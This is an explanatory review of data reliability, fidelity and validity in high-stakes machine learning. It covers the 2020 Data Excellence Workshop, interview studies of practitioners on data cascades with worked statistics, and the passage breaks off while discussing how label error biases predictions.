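# Data reliability and fidelity in high-stakes machine learning

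## What reliability and fidelity of data mean

In machine learning, developers gather data, attach answers to them, and run a program that adjusts a model until its outputs match those answers. Bad data therefore make bad systems, which do the most damage where mistakes hurt people. Reliability and fidelity matter especially in these uses. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the collection or labeling would give the same data. Fidelity is the degree to which a dataset represents the phenomenon that its users take it to describe.

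### From an eye to a dataset

A program might screen photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of disease. The phenomenon, meaning the thing in the world that the data are about, is damage in a patient's eye. The nurse who photographs the eye is the data collector, the person who records data in the field. In other projects, this might be a health worker, a wildlife patroller or a farmer. An annotator then labels the photograph. For simple tasks the annotator may be a paid crowd worker, but here it is a domain expert, someone with expert knowledge of the field where the system will be used, such as an eye doctor.

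The label is the answer attached to an example, here "disease" or "no disease", and the model learns to predict it. When two doctors disagree about a photograph, a team may use adjudication, in which experts discuss or review the case until they settle on a label. The result becomes the reference label, which developers treat as correct for training or testing. They often call it "ground truth", although it is still an expert opinion. A team without doctors' grades might instead use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for them, such as whether the hospital later billed the patient for eye treatment. That proxy would miss everyone who had the disease and never came back.

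The photographs and their labels make up the dataset. Developers train the model on one part of it and hold back the rest as a test set. In deployment, a nurse in another town photographs a new patient, and the model's output helps decide whether that patient sees a doctor. How well this works depends partly on coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains the kinds of cases the deployed system will be used on. It also depends on drift, a change over time in instruments, surroundings or behavior that makes live data differ from training data. If something goes wrong, the team will want the provenance of its data, the record of where they came from and what people did to them.

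A use of machine learning is high-stakes when its errors can harm people or other living beings. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a study of 53 practitioners, lists road safety, credit assessment and the prediction of wildlife poaching among high-stakes uses. The term covers more than what engineers call safety-critical systems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives nuclear reactors, automobiles and airplanes as examples of those. Credit assessment is also high-stakes because a wrongly refused loan can ruin a family, even though it causes no physical accident.

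High-stakes projects also tend to start with worse data. Companies log every click on a website, but Sambasivan and colleagues point out that in many rural areas nobody consistently records how far people walk for water. They introduced the term data cascade for a chain of compounding harms that starts with a data problem and is usually noticed late. In one of their cases, developers trained eye-screening models on noise-free images to get high performance, and in live use the models failed to predict the disease when images had small specks of dust on them.

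In conventional software, the written requirements would cover a problem like a dusty lens. Machine learning often has no such document. Its components "are specified by their training data", according to a National Academies report, so a gap in the dataset is a gap in the specification. The same report calls for tools that would let engineers state data requirements first and then collect data to meet them.

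### The four properties of the 2020 workshop

Much of the vocabulary comes from the first Data Excellence Workshop, held online on October 26, 2020, alongside HCOMP, a conference on combining human and machine work. The organizers were Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo of Google, and Matthew Lease and Mike Schaekermann, who were each affiliated with both Amazon and a university. More than 100 people from 60 institutions took part.

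The organizers of the Data Excellence Workshop took software engineering as their model. They say programmers learned to review and test code after expensive disasters, including spacecraft that exploded because of a numerical overflow or a missing hyphen. Data work had no comparable discipline. *DEW2020* (2020), the workshop's call for papers, also gives an economic reason for the neglect, taken from the researcher Panos Ipeirotis. Buyers of crowd labels cannot easily see quality, so they compare prices, and careful sellers drop out of the market.

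The call names four properties of good data. It treats reliability as internal to the data, covering consistency, replicability and reproducibility. It argues, without a worked case, that people can draw any conclusion they like from irreproducible data and appear to be guided by evidence when the work is "dangerously hunch driven".

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes some of the places where *reliability* can fail. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between people who judge the same thing, such as two doctors looking at one photograph. Test-retest reliability is consistency from one occasion to the next, as when the nurse photographs the same eye again a week later. A project can do well on one and badly on the other, but few projects find out, because one-off data collection is typical, as Inel (2023)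 observes in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*.

*Fidelity* is how well a dataset matches the world. Users often assume that a dataset represents its phenomenon accurately and comprehensively, which according to the call "is almost never the case". One example in the call is a collection of sentences for sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative. If all the sentences come from Wikipedia, a system trained on them may do worse on news articles or in other languages. In the call's other example, data from one user appear in both the training set and the test set. Even if every record is accurate, the test then includes a user the system was trained on, while most users in deployment will be new. Putting data from a patient's left eye in the training set and from the right eye in the test set would cause the same problem.

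*Validity* is the degree to which data measure and help explain what they are meant to, judged by evidence from outside the dataset. The workshop's call says, "You cannot validate the data by itself!" Its example is school grades, which education researchers check against students' later outcomes. For the eye photographs, the outside evidence might be a fuller examination of the same patients, or their eyesight five years later. *Data Excellence for AI* (Aroyo, Lease and colleagues, 2021), the workshop's report, adds that a valid dataset must allow for complexity and ambiguity in the thing it measures. A yes-or-no label is therefore questionable for a disease that comes in degrees.

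*Maintainability* means keeping data usable over time. The workshop's example is a knowledge graph, a very large store of linked facts, which has much the same upkeep problems as a large program. According to the call, such data should have documentation and clear owners, and nobody should copy or fork it without recording why.

These properties overlap. The workshop describes reliability as an internal aspect of validity, and fidelity and validity both concern how data relate to the world. They differ mostly in that fidelity concerns whether the data include the right cases and depict them properly, while validity concerns whether the recorded quantity is related to other things as one would expect.

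"Data Desiderata: Reliability and Fidelity in High-stakes AI", one of the workshop's three contributed papers, paired reliability with fidelity. Its first author was Shivani Kapania, then at Google Research in Bangalore, and her six co-authors included Paritosh and Aroyo, which explains the shared vocabulary. According to a two-sentence summary by Aroyo and colleagues, the paper draws on interviews with 53 practitioners in India, East and West African countries and the United States, presents reliability and fidelity as two essential requirements in high-stakes domains, and discusses strategies for improving them. The summary doesn't define the terms or list the strategies, so the definitions above rest on the workshop's wider documents.

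### One without the other

*Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) compares measurements to darts, a standard picture in philosophy of science, to distinguish accuracy from precision. Accuracy is how close a dart lands to the bullseye. Precision is how closely repeated throws cluster, even if the cluster is far from the center. Reliability resembles precision. Fidelity includes accuracy but also requires that a dataset contain eyes from the right patients, which the dartboard comparison doesn't capture.

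Suppose a city clinic supplies 1,000 photographs to the developers of a model. One technician takes them all with a well-kept camera in a darkened room and discards any blurred ones. Two doctors label them independently and agree on 980. The dataset is highly reliable, because the results would hardly change if the clinic repeated the exercise next month. The developers then install the model at village health posts, where three photographs in ten are blurred or dusty. The clinic dataset contains no such photographs, so it represents the villages badly.

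Now suppose another team draws 1,000 photographs at random from the village posts, blur and dust included. In this sample 200 eyes have the disease. The grading instructions are vague and the doctors hurry. Each doctor misses 60 of the 200 diseased eyes and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 healthy ones. Each therefore flags 200 photographs, which happens to be the true total. But if their slips fall independently, only about 100 photographs appear on both lists:

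- diseased eyes that both flag: 200 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 98
- healthy eyes that both flag: 800 × 0.075 × 0.075 = 4.5

A third doctor would produce yet another list. The village dataset still has the right cameras, patients and share of disease, so a health official could use it to estimate how many eye doctors the district needs. But nobody should use one of its labels to decide whether a particular patient needs treatment.

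Faithful labels need at least some repeatability, but even perfectly repeatable labels can be unfaithful. Similarly, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, and a highly unreliable measure cannot be valid. The village dataset is faithful in its photographs and totals, but much less so in its individual labels. If the doctors chose labels by flipping coins, they would flag about 500 eyes, and even the total would be wrong.

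### Why a good test score settles neither question

Developers usually judge a model by goodness of fit, meaning how well it matches a dataset. The common measures are accuracy (the share of answers that are right), F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number) and AUC (which reflects how well the model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones). Developers compute these on a held-out test set so that a model cannot score well by memorizing its training examples, but this does not guard against faults that the training and test sets share.

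Say the clinic's model gets 95 percent of clear photographs right and 60 percent of blurred ones. Its test set comes from the clinic, so every photograph in it is clear and the score is 95 percent. In the villages the expected accuracy is

0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5 percent.

Errors rise from 5 in 100 to more than 15 in 100, and no analysis of the test set could have shown this increase. More photographs from the clinic would not help either, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

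The village dataset has the opposite problem, because it can make a model's test score too low. A model that detects the disease perfectly would score 88 percent against the labels of one of the hurried doctors, because that doctor got 120 photographs wrong. A team that chose between the two projects by test score would therefore prefer the flawed model.

A high test score doesn't prove that the labels are reliable. If a single doctor labels all the images and always mistakes a certain reflection for damage, the model can learn the same mistake and score well because the test labels contain it too. The error would show up only if a second doctor labeled the same images.

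Aroyo and colleagues argue that goodness-of-fit measures don't capture how well the dataset fits the real problem. They add that dataset builders often make matters worse by filtering out examples on which annotators disagree, or by merging the disagreement into one answer. The test then lacks hard cases that the model will still meet in use. In a later version of the argument, *Data Excellence for AI*, Lease and Paritosh (2022) describe a circular practice in which people judge the quality of data against "ground truth" that is itself annotated data. They found no standardized measures of data quality, and saw developers relying instead on model scores and on product statistics after launch. Relying on statistics after launch may be tolerable for a shopping app, but in eye screening it means that problems may be found only after they have affected patients.

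Checking reliability and fidelity requires information that the test set lacks. Somebody has to repeat part of the work of producing the data to check its reliability, and look at where the system will be used to check its fidelity. Google PAIR, the company's research group on people and AI, advises developers to ask whether users will have time to take good photographs and, if not, to leave some noise in the training data. At the workshop, Andrea Olgiati proposed running small automatic checks on a dataset as it grows, similar to unit tests in software. Checking that labels have the right format is easy, but Olgiati also wanted tests of whether they have the right meaning and magnitude, which are hard to write without a domain expert.

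### Other uses of the words

Older work on data quality starts from the user. *Beyond accuracy* (Wang and Strong, 1996) defines data quality as fitness for use by "data consumers" and reports two surveys of what such consumers care about. In the first, 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience helped produce a list of 179 attributes. In the second, 355 business-school alumni rated 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9. Accuracy ranked first with an average of 1.77, but most of the other attributes also mattered. The final framework has four families: quality in the data themselves, quality relative to the task, clear representation, and access. In one case, a manufacturer could not combine its sales to a single customer because the customer had many different customer numbers, so the data were unfit for that task even if each sales record was repeatable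 and true.

Fitness for use is thus the broader idea, and it rightly ties quality to a task. But it lets the consumer of the data judge quality, which is a weakness in machine learning. The consumer of a training set is the model's developer, and a developer who relies on test scores will judge the clinic dataset fit for use. The patients in the villages, who are harmed by the model's errors, are not consumers of the data in this sense.

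Medical regulators use "reliability" more broadly than the workshop did. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on health records as evidence includes accuracy, completeness and traceability in the term, so a file with gaps can be unreliable even if every repetition reproduces the same gaps. Others apply the word to systems instead of data. For example, a Princeton University document on testing AI agents divides their reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

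In work on synthetic data, the artificial records that a program generates to imitate real ones, "fidelity" instead means closeness to the real dataset. A perfect imitation of the clinic's photographs would have high fidelity in this sense, but it would serve the villages no better than the originals.

### Whether there is anything to be faithful to

Many scholars of science hold that data are never raw. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of public health data by Pine and Liboiron, who found that values and decisions determine "what is counted and what is excluded". Google PAIR similarly notes that equipment and lighting affect even a simple image. In the eye project, somebody chose which part of the retina to photograph and how brightly to light it, and somebody else decided that a disease with many stages should get a yes-or-no label. Another team would choose differently and get different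 data. The objection is that if every dataset is a product of such choices, there is no plain reality to compare it with, and calling it faithful means presenting one team's choices as fact.

Bokulich and Parker accept that people make data, which they define as records of the results of a process of inquiry. But that process involves interacting with the world, and the world partly causes the result. Their example is a rain gauge affected by wind. One meteorologist corrects the reading for wind to get a better estimate of rainfall. Another, who already knows the rainfall, uses the same reading to estimate the wind. The reading has no single fixed meaning, but neither meteorologist could use it to estimate the mass of a distant asteroid. We can ask whether data are adequate for a particular purpose, and some answers are better than others.

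Processing can improve fidelity. *Data, Text & Simulation*, a post on the blog Extinct about Bokulich's work on fossils, distinguishes the purity of data, or how little they have been processed, from their fidelity. Very pure fossil data carry all the biases of the fossil record, and correcting them can bring them closer to the truth. The post concludes that good data have high fidelity for a particular purpose, since no dataset can be optimized for every task. On this view, the clinic photographs are faithful enough for a model used only in the clinic. They are not faithful enough for one used in the villages, and that is a matter of fact, whatever choices went into making them.

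Bokulich and Parker also reject the opposite mistake, which they find in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who has graphed a deer population. He holds that, for this scientist, asking whether a theory fits the graph is the same as asking whether it fits the deer. Bokulich and Parker answer that scientists routinely distinguish the two, and that much of their work consists of correcting the graph. A developer who treats a test score as performance in the field makes much the same mistake.

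*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that judging data by purpose can stop being a good tool when the people who generate data and the people who use them are separate. This separation is common in machine learning, where developers often train on datasets that other people collected for another purpose. The problem seems to lie more in what developers know than in the standard itself. Developers who inherit the clinic's photographs can state their purpose exactly and still be unable to judge whether the data suit it, if nobody recorded that the technician threw the blurred ones away.

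## What practitioners in different countries report

Between May and July 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build high-stakes machine learning systems about how data go wrong in their projects. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes. Twenty-three of the participants were in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 were in the United States, and 14 were in Africa (ten in Nigeria, two in Kenya, and one each in Ghana and Uganda).

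### The 2020 interviews

Twenty-eight participants worked at startups, 16 at large companies and nine at universities, and 45 of the 53 were men. Most were engineers or founders. Nineteen worked on health, ten on food and farming, and seven each on the environment and on credit and finance. The rest had more scattered subjects, including poaching and marine life. (The published counts by field add up to 54, one too many.)

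The researchers recruited participants through developer communities, mailing lists, professional networks and personal contacts, and used snowball sampling, in which early participants refer others. They stopped recruiting when new interviews no longer added new themes. They held every interview in English and, because of the pandemic, remotely. They asked where a project's data came from, how the team judged its quality, who was accountable for the data, and what incentives people had to take care of it.

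Two researchers then read the transcripts independently and repeatedly, and sorted what people had said into categories, which the whole group refined in discussion. A figure such as 32.1 percent is the share of participants whose transcript contains an account of the problem. The team didn't calculate how often the two readers agreed because it considered the categories part of the process rather than a result, a view many qualitative researchers share. But the percentages are results, and each depends on someone's judgment about which category a story belongs in. Without a measure of agreement, the reliability of those judgments is unknown.

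### Data cascades

A data cascade, a chain of compounding harms caused by a data problem, leaves a project with technical debt. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced that metaphor in 1992, comparing flaws left in software to a loan that accrues interest until it is repaid.

One Indian team built and deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers objected that the predicted places were wrong, and when the developers worked through the problem with them, the developers learned that most poaching attacks had never been entered in the data. The patrols were already short of resources, so sending them to the wrong area risked leaving another open to poachers. Developers of wildlife models in the study said they realized only afterwards that they should have recorded details such as whether a person was a villager or a poacher, whether land was farm or forest, and where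 the water was.

Most cascades began when a team defined or collected its data, and came to light when the model was being tested or used. The worst took two to three years to appear. Some cascades only wasted a team's time. Others led teams to discard datasets or abandon projects, ruined relations with partners, or harmed the people the system was meant to help. The study gives no counts of these outcomes.

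Forty-nine participants (92 percent) had experienced at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3 percent) reported two or more in a single project.

### Four causes

Sambasivan and colleagues sort the cascades by what set them off. They publish percentages, from which one can work back to the number of people in each region:

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
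|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unstable physical world | 29 (54.7%) | 13 (56.5%) | 6 (42.9%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Too little domain expertise | 23 (43.4%) | 11 (47.8%) | 8 (57.1%) | 4 (25.0%) |
| Conflicting rewards | 17 (32.1%) | 7 (30.4%) | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (12.5%) |
| Poor documentation | 11 (20.8%) | 4 (17.4%) | 5 (35.7%) | 2 (12.5%) |

The most common cause of cascades was deploying systems in a physical world that keeps changing. Teams trained their systems on tidy data and then used them where cameras shift in the wind, regulations change and people alter their habits. These cascades took the longest to show and almost always appeared after launch.

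Developers did harm through small decisions, such as throwing out records, correcting values and merging files, in subjects they didn't know well. Many had access to experts, but brought them in to collect data or to find out why a finished model was failing. Advice at that later stage can come too late to fix the data, because a team can afford to collect some data, such as those from an underwater survey, only once. One developer of a writing tool for students had not considered how it would treat pupils from poor families or those who write in a different style of English.

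Conflicting rewards arose where a project depended on nurses, farmers or patrollers who already had a full job and got little or nothing for the extra recording. Managers at the partner organizations might gain a joint publication or press coverage, but these didn't benefit the staff who typed in the data. Poor documentation left developers without details such as when the data was collected or with what equipment, so they had to guess the missing details or discard the dataset.

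These causes overlap. The table contains 80 reports from at most 53 people, and several would fit in more than one row. For example, if nurses record too little because nobody has told them what the data are for, a reader could reasonably file the case under rewards or documentation.

### How far the regions differ

The widest gap in the table is in reports of conflicting rewards, which came from 8 of 14 people in the African sample and 2 of 16 in the American one. Because the samples are so small, the gap could be due to chance.

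Ten of these 30 people reported the problem. Suppose region makes no difference, so that the ten reports fall among the 30 people like cards from a shuffled deck. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten people out of 30. The number of ways that include at least eight from the African sample is

(3,003 × 120) + (2,002 × 16) + (1,001 × 1) = 393,393.

In the first product, 3,003 is the number of ways to pick eight of the 14 people in the African sample, and 120 is the number of ways to pick two of the 16 in the American sample. The other products are the same calculation for nine and one, and for ten and none. The total is 1.3 percent of all the possibilities, or 1.9 percent after adding the splits that are at least as unlikely in the opposite direction. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and a result under 5 percent conventionally counts as significant.

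The result is fragile, though. It is the most striking of the 12 comparisons the table allows, four causes for each of three pairs of regions. The simplest correction for having picked it out is to multiply its probability by 12, which gives 22 percent. If the readers had filed one more American interview under conflicting rewards, the uncorrected probability would have been 5.7 percent. The gap in the top row, where Americans reported more trouble than Africans, is even weaker evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that unlikely 46 percent of the time.

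How the participants were recruited is a bigger problem, because no calculation can correct for it. Fisher's test treats the 30 people as independent, but snowball sampling tends to bring in people who know each other and may share an employer, a partner hospital or a grievance. Some of these participants evidently worked together. The study attributes one remark jointly to three people in American healthcare, and describes two others planning the data for a single expedition. One bad partnership could therefore count two or three times. Nobody knows how developers within reach of a Google team's contacts differ from other developers. And since ten of the 14 people in the African sample were in Nigeria, its percentages are weak evidence about East Africa.

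Teams in different regions also tended to do different kinds of work. Most American teams started from existing satellite images, sensor readings and public datasets, while most of the African and Indian teams collected data themselves with partners in the field. A team that downloads satellite images doesn't have to worry about giving nurses or patrollers the wrong incentives. The gap may therefore have less to do with the country than with who gathers the data. If so, two American teams would differ in the same way if one of them had to send people out to collect data. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

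### Why data work comes last

Seventy-four percent of participants had collected data from scratch. High-stakes projects often need records that nobody has, such as those of a particular disease in one district or a single species in one reserve. Many developers admitted they were unprepared to collect their own data, and some gave up on projects because of it.

Reusing data also caused problems. An American clean-energy team trained a model on satellite data from the northeastern United States but couldn't apply it in the target area, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. Other teams reused surveys made for other purposes, such as studying migration, and found that the surveys lacked the variables a model needs. When data are this scarce, it is hard to discard even bad examples.

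Developers' training hadn't prepared them for data work. Courses used small, clean datasets that practitioners call toy datasets, such as a well-known extract from the US census. Students learned to fit models to these but were seldom taught to plan data collection, instruct annotators, document a dataset or handle live data. "In real life, we never see clean data", said a developer working on healthcare in West Africa. An American professor said much the same of computer scientists in general. Data work got little attention whether developers had specialized in AI at graduate school, as most of the Americans had, or taught themselves AI after a computer science degree, as most of the Indians and Africans had.

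Career incentives also favored work on models. New models led to publications and citations, which led to jobs, whereas improvements to a dataset were hard to track and brought little credit. A participant in Indian healthcare made the remark that gave the study its title, about everyone wanting to do the model work. Clients added to the pressure by expecting what participants called magic, and some developers tuned their models to score well in a demonstration. Funders were reluctant to pay for careful data collection and labeling, especially in India and in East and West Africa, where margins were thin.

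These habits came from consumer technology, where they do less harm. Participants said that advertising systems typically aim for 70 to 75 percent accuracy, while in their own work every extra percentage point mattered. One participant working on eye disease pointed out that a patient the model wrongly clears may go blind.

Sambasivan and colleagues want conferences to treat research on data as mainstream work and to require an account of where a dataset came from. They also want employers to count dataset maintenance toward promotion. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021), a later summary for a general audience, adds proposals for open dataset banks for lower-income countries and standard measures of data quality to use alongside the familiar measures of model performance. These proposals follow sensibly from what participants said, but the study tested none of them.

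### Teams with the fewest cascades

According to Sambasivan and colleagues, the teams with the fewest data cascades checked their work at every step instead of waiting for the launch, and ran their models often. They stayed in close touch with domain experts and field partners, kept clear records of their data, and regularly checked incoming data. Much of this resembles good practice in software engineering, where programmers review each other's code and agree in advance who is responsible for what.

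Frequent runs would help teams find missing data earlier. A team that trains a rough model on the first 200 records may discover that a column is missing while the nurses are still collecting data, rather than after all 20,000 records are in and the budget is spent.

The researchers conclude that cascades were largely avoidable, but that avoiding them took money, time, stable regulations and accessible experts as well as good practices. This makes it harder to tell whether the practices prevented the problems, since a rich team with a hospital next door can afford frequent checks and might have had fewer problems without them. The study doesn't give the number of teams in this group or compare them with others that had similar means. Its advice is plausible and takes few resources to follow, but the evidence for it is a pattern the researchers noticed in a set of conversations.

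### What developers could and couldn't report

Travel restrictions kept the researchers from watching anyone work, so they relied on developers' accounts of what went wrong. Developers can describe a project's collapse with some authority, but their explanations of why it collapsed are less certain. Seventeen people blamed partners with other priorities, but no nurse, farmer or patroller took part in the study. The claim that field workers knew too little about data comes entirely from people who wanted more data from them.

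Participants could also report only the cascades they had noticed. If the worst take two or three years to surface, a young startup might have one without knowing it, so the 92 percent may be too low for the sample. The figure is also the share of participants who reported a cascade, so it can't be read as the share of projects that fail. Somebody with five years of experience has had many chances to run into at least one data problem, particularly when the definition covers everything from wasted effort to injury.

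The study had no comparison group from a lower-stakes field such as online shopping, so it cannot show whether high-stakes projects have more cascades or just more severe ones. Sambasivan and colleagues suspect that similar problems exist throughout AI development.

All six researchers worked at Google, and participants knew this, which could have biased their answers in either direction. A founder might play down failures in front of a powerful company, or dwell on them to please interviewers who plainly cared about data. Two of the researchers, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo, helped organize the Data Excellence Workshop in the same year, so the findings supported a case they were already making. The percentages deserve less trust than the individual stories, which remain credible because they are specific, come from several countries, and in many cases describe the speaker's own mistakes.

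### When everyone agrees that data matter

Neglect doesn't fully explain problems with data quality, because practitioners who prioritize data also report them. Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024), in *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, interviewed ten Google colleagues who work on data for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. All ten named data quality as their main priority and biggest difficulty, but they had no common definition of it. One said that people disagree about whether a given training dataset is good and that there is no objective way to settle the question.

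Every participant checked data by looking through a spreadsheet, and most also wrote their own analysis code. One read the first ten examples and perhaps a few from the middle. If 5 percent of a dataset is faulty, a random sample of ten examples will contain no faulty ones about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599), and the top of a spreadsheet is not a random sample. The participants knew that they tended to see what they expected. They also believed that other people probably had better tools, but the interviews revealed no such tool in general use.

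It was also unclear who was responsible for checking the data. A model developer said their side assumes the data team has fixed everything, and looks at the data only if the trained model behaves oddly. A data pipeline engineer described training sets, assembled from many teams' contributions, that "nobody really reviews" because nobody can.

The toolmakers interviewed blamed the lack of common tools on the field being too new for people to know what they needed, while model developers thought their needs were too particular for any shared tool. But when Qian and colleagues asked what those needs were, the answers overlapped a good deal. Six people wanted a summary of what a dataset contains and a way to pull out the relevant parts. This partly supports the toolmakers' explanation. The interviews also show that a team can care a great deal about data quality and still have no test for it.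 However, ten half-hour interviews inside one company can't show how common any of this is elsewhere, and tools have changed since.

Quality may also be hard to define because the work changes as a model is developed. For *Emerging Data Practices*, Alvarado Garcia, Candello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who handle data at three stages of language-model development. They found that what people do, rely on and are unsure about differs from stage to stage.

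### A chain without an owner

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) give the most recent detailed account in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Between April and June 2026, they interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organizations for 45 to 60 minutes each. Nine of the practitioners worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, three in telecommunications, three in data services or foundation models (large general-purpose models), and one in industrial automation. The researchers deliberately emphasized self-driving because its demands on data are unusually strict.

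Older driving software had separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a path and controlling the car, and an engineer could inspect what each part passed to the next. Many newer systems are end-to-end: a single model turns camera images directly into driving commands. One participant spoke of a "pixel to torque" problem. When the car does something wrong, the fault may be in the image, the training data or the model. Engineers have no intermediate result to inspect, so they have to experiment, for instance by comparing versions of the model.

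The division of labor makes this harder. Different teams are responsible for data sources, models and checks, and two participants said nobody was responsible for the whole chain from source to behavior. A defect can then pass through several stages, each of which looks correct to the team in charge of it. In one case, an unbalanced mix of regions in the training data biased the model's driving toward one direction. Each recording may have been accurate, in which case a team that checked only its own records would have found nothing wrong.

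Gopinath and colleagues see five conditions behind such failures. Organizations reuse data for purposes its collectors never intended, so nobody has set a standard for the new use. There is too much data for people to inspect. Models absorb the data into their behavior, where nobody can look up a faulty record. AI systems also produce data, including labels, artificial examples and stored notes. Finally, each team's responsibility for the data ends when it hands the data on.

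An automotive engineer could not check every lane marking in the team's three-dimensional training scans, and automatic checks couldn't catch markings in the wrong place. The team therefore trained a first model on the existing labels and ran it over all the data. Where the model's output was unusually far from the label, the engineer assumed the label was wrong and sent it for correction. This method can find errors across far more data than people could review. But because the model learned from the same kind of labels, comparing its output with them can't reveal mistakes that the annotators make consistently.

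Participants also reported problems with AI-generated data. One said that artificial examples made from a few real ones cluster around them, so the dataset grows without covering the difficult cases between categories. Another, however, trusted artificial scenes more than real ones for depth measurements, because real outdoor readings were so poor. A third described a coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks by itself, whose stored notes had become corrupted. It gave strange answers until somebody cleared its memory. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in any depth, and the researchers call their finding about it emergent.

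Most of the 2026 participants were not neglecting data. Gopinath and colleagues stress that defects spread even in mature development environments, which the 2021 explanation about undervalued work doesn't fully account for. Promotions for data work would not by themselves give anyone authority over a chain that crosses five teams. The researchers propose that organizations assign an owner to the chain and that every dataset come with evidence that it suits its particular use. They have not yet tested either idea in a company. Their study shares some weaknesses with the earlier one, including recruitment through professional networks and no measure of agreement on the coding, which one person did. They present the five conditions as an interpretation and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

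### Later evidence from other countries

Career incentives have changed little in universities. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 researchers who build AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies. Most were academics in richer countries. One said that a doctoral student may spend months on engineering to get such a system into use, with no clear route to a publication, while classmates publish three papers a year. Another had added needless technical improvements to papers so that reviewers would accept the fieldwork. Interviewees again reported gaps in training, here in statistics, field experiments and software development.

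These interviews are a useful check on the 2021 study because they began from a different question. Majumdar and colleagues asked why projects never reach the people they are for, and the researchers brought up data without being asked. One team spent about half a year finding out what data its partner held, and learned that the partner had never collected the data the project needed. But participants also talked about money, lawyers, staff turnover and partners who didn't want the system, like the wildlife rangers who asked for better shoes and guns. People who spend 75 minutes answering questions about data will naturally trace their failures to data, when for many projects it may have been one obstacle among several.

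Practitioners in Brazil also report a shortage of domain knowledge. In *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, Villamizar and Lopes (2024) analyzed survey answers from 72 practitioners, who complained of poor understanding of the problem and the business, and of low customer involvement. Data scientists did most of the work of establishing what a system should do, much like the developers in the 2021 study who made decisions outside their own field. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, a 2024 international survey, found that difficulty understanding the problem was by far the most common complaint, ahead of managing expectations and data quality. The Brazilian answers also come from an international survey, quite possibly the same one, so the two results may not be independent.

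Later work on India and Africa shifts attention from missing data to existing data that can't be used. *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture* (2026) reports that India produces large amounts of public farming data, yet AI in farming remains mostly at the pilot stage. The paper blames the data infrastructure more than the algorithms. Records need stable identifiers, machine-readable formats, dates that line up and terms that mean the same thing across sources, and even the country's most advanced schemes meet these needs only partly. A developer may therefore have to collect data that an agency already has. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of AI for health in Africa, many participants described data as scarce, but some said that health data are not inherently scarce there and that the problem is accessing and using them. Remote areas are an exception, since they are hard to reach and datasets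 tend to leave them out.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, reports that more of them now know about responsible AI and that companies have made the work more routine. It also finds that practitioners often still lack the expertise, training and organizational backing to do it well. The review covers much more than data, so it supports the 2021 findings on training and incentives only in a general way. None of these later studies repeats the comparison of conflicting rewards between regions.

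At least one project planned for these problems from the start. Google Research and the AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda worked with local experts across Sub-Saharan Africa to build datasets. According to *Amplify Initiative* (2025), the organizers had to decide which experts they needed, what those experts should know to produce good data, which tools would make the work easier, and what the experts should get in return. The 155 experts used an Android app to produce 8,091 annotated queries in seven languages.

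## Choosing what the label stands for

A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but its records contain bills, diagnoses, lab results and admission dates, not a direct measure of need. Someone has to choose one of these, or a mixture of them, as the label. The model will then predict that quantity, whether or not it matches need.

### From a goal to a column of data

In measurement theory, a construct is the thing a team wants to measure. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) gives the example of a math exam, where the construct is the student's ability and the exam gives it a score. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct.

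Labels that sound factual can raise the same problem. In one US Federal Reserve dataset, people count as having defaulted if they were 90 days late on at least one account, or if a new collection-agency account or public record item appeared in their file. Somebody who forgot to pay a store card for three months therefore gets the same label as somebody who stopped paying a mortgage. Crime is even harder to label because developers can't observe who commits it. They use arrests or convictions instead, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

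In the textbook procedure, a researcher defines a construct and then collects data to measure it. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care, who mostly started with existing data instead, tried a label, looked at the results and adjusted the label. They weighed validity against accuracy, simplicity, cost and ease of use at other sites.

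Participants often compromised on validity, perhaps because no single number measures it. By contrast, one participant had a firm rule for accuracy and would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. Another, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. But the model's inputs included kidney markers closely related to the new label, so the model already had part of the information it was supposed to predict. The participant accepted this in a demonstration of a new method but would have been stricter in a clinic. Fifteen interviews can't show how common such switches are, but they do show that a team can raise its score by changing what the model predicts.

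### Random and patterned error

Call the true outcome Y, the label L and the difference between them e:

L = Y + e

Given enough data, a typical model that predicts a number learns the average label among patients with similar records. That average is the average true outcome plus the average label error, so the errors bias the predictions unless they cancel out.

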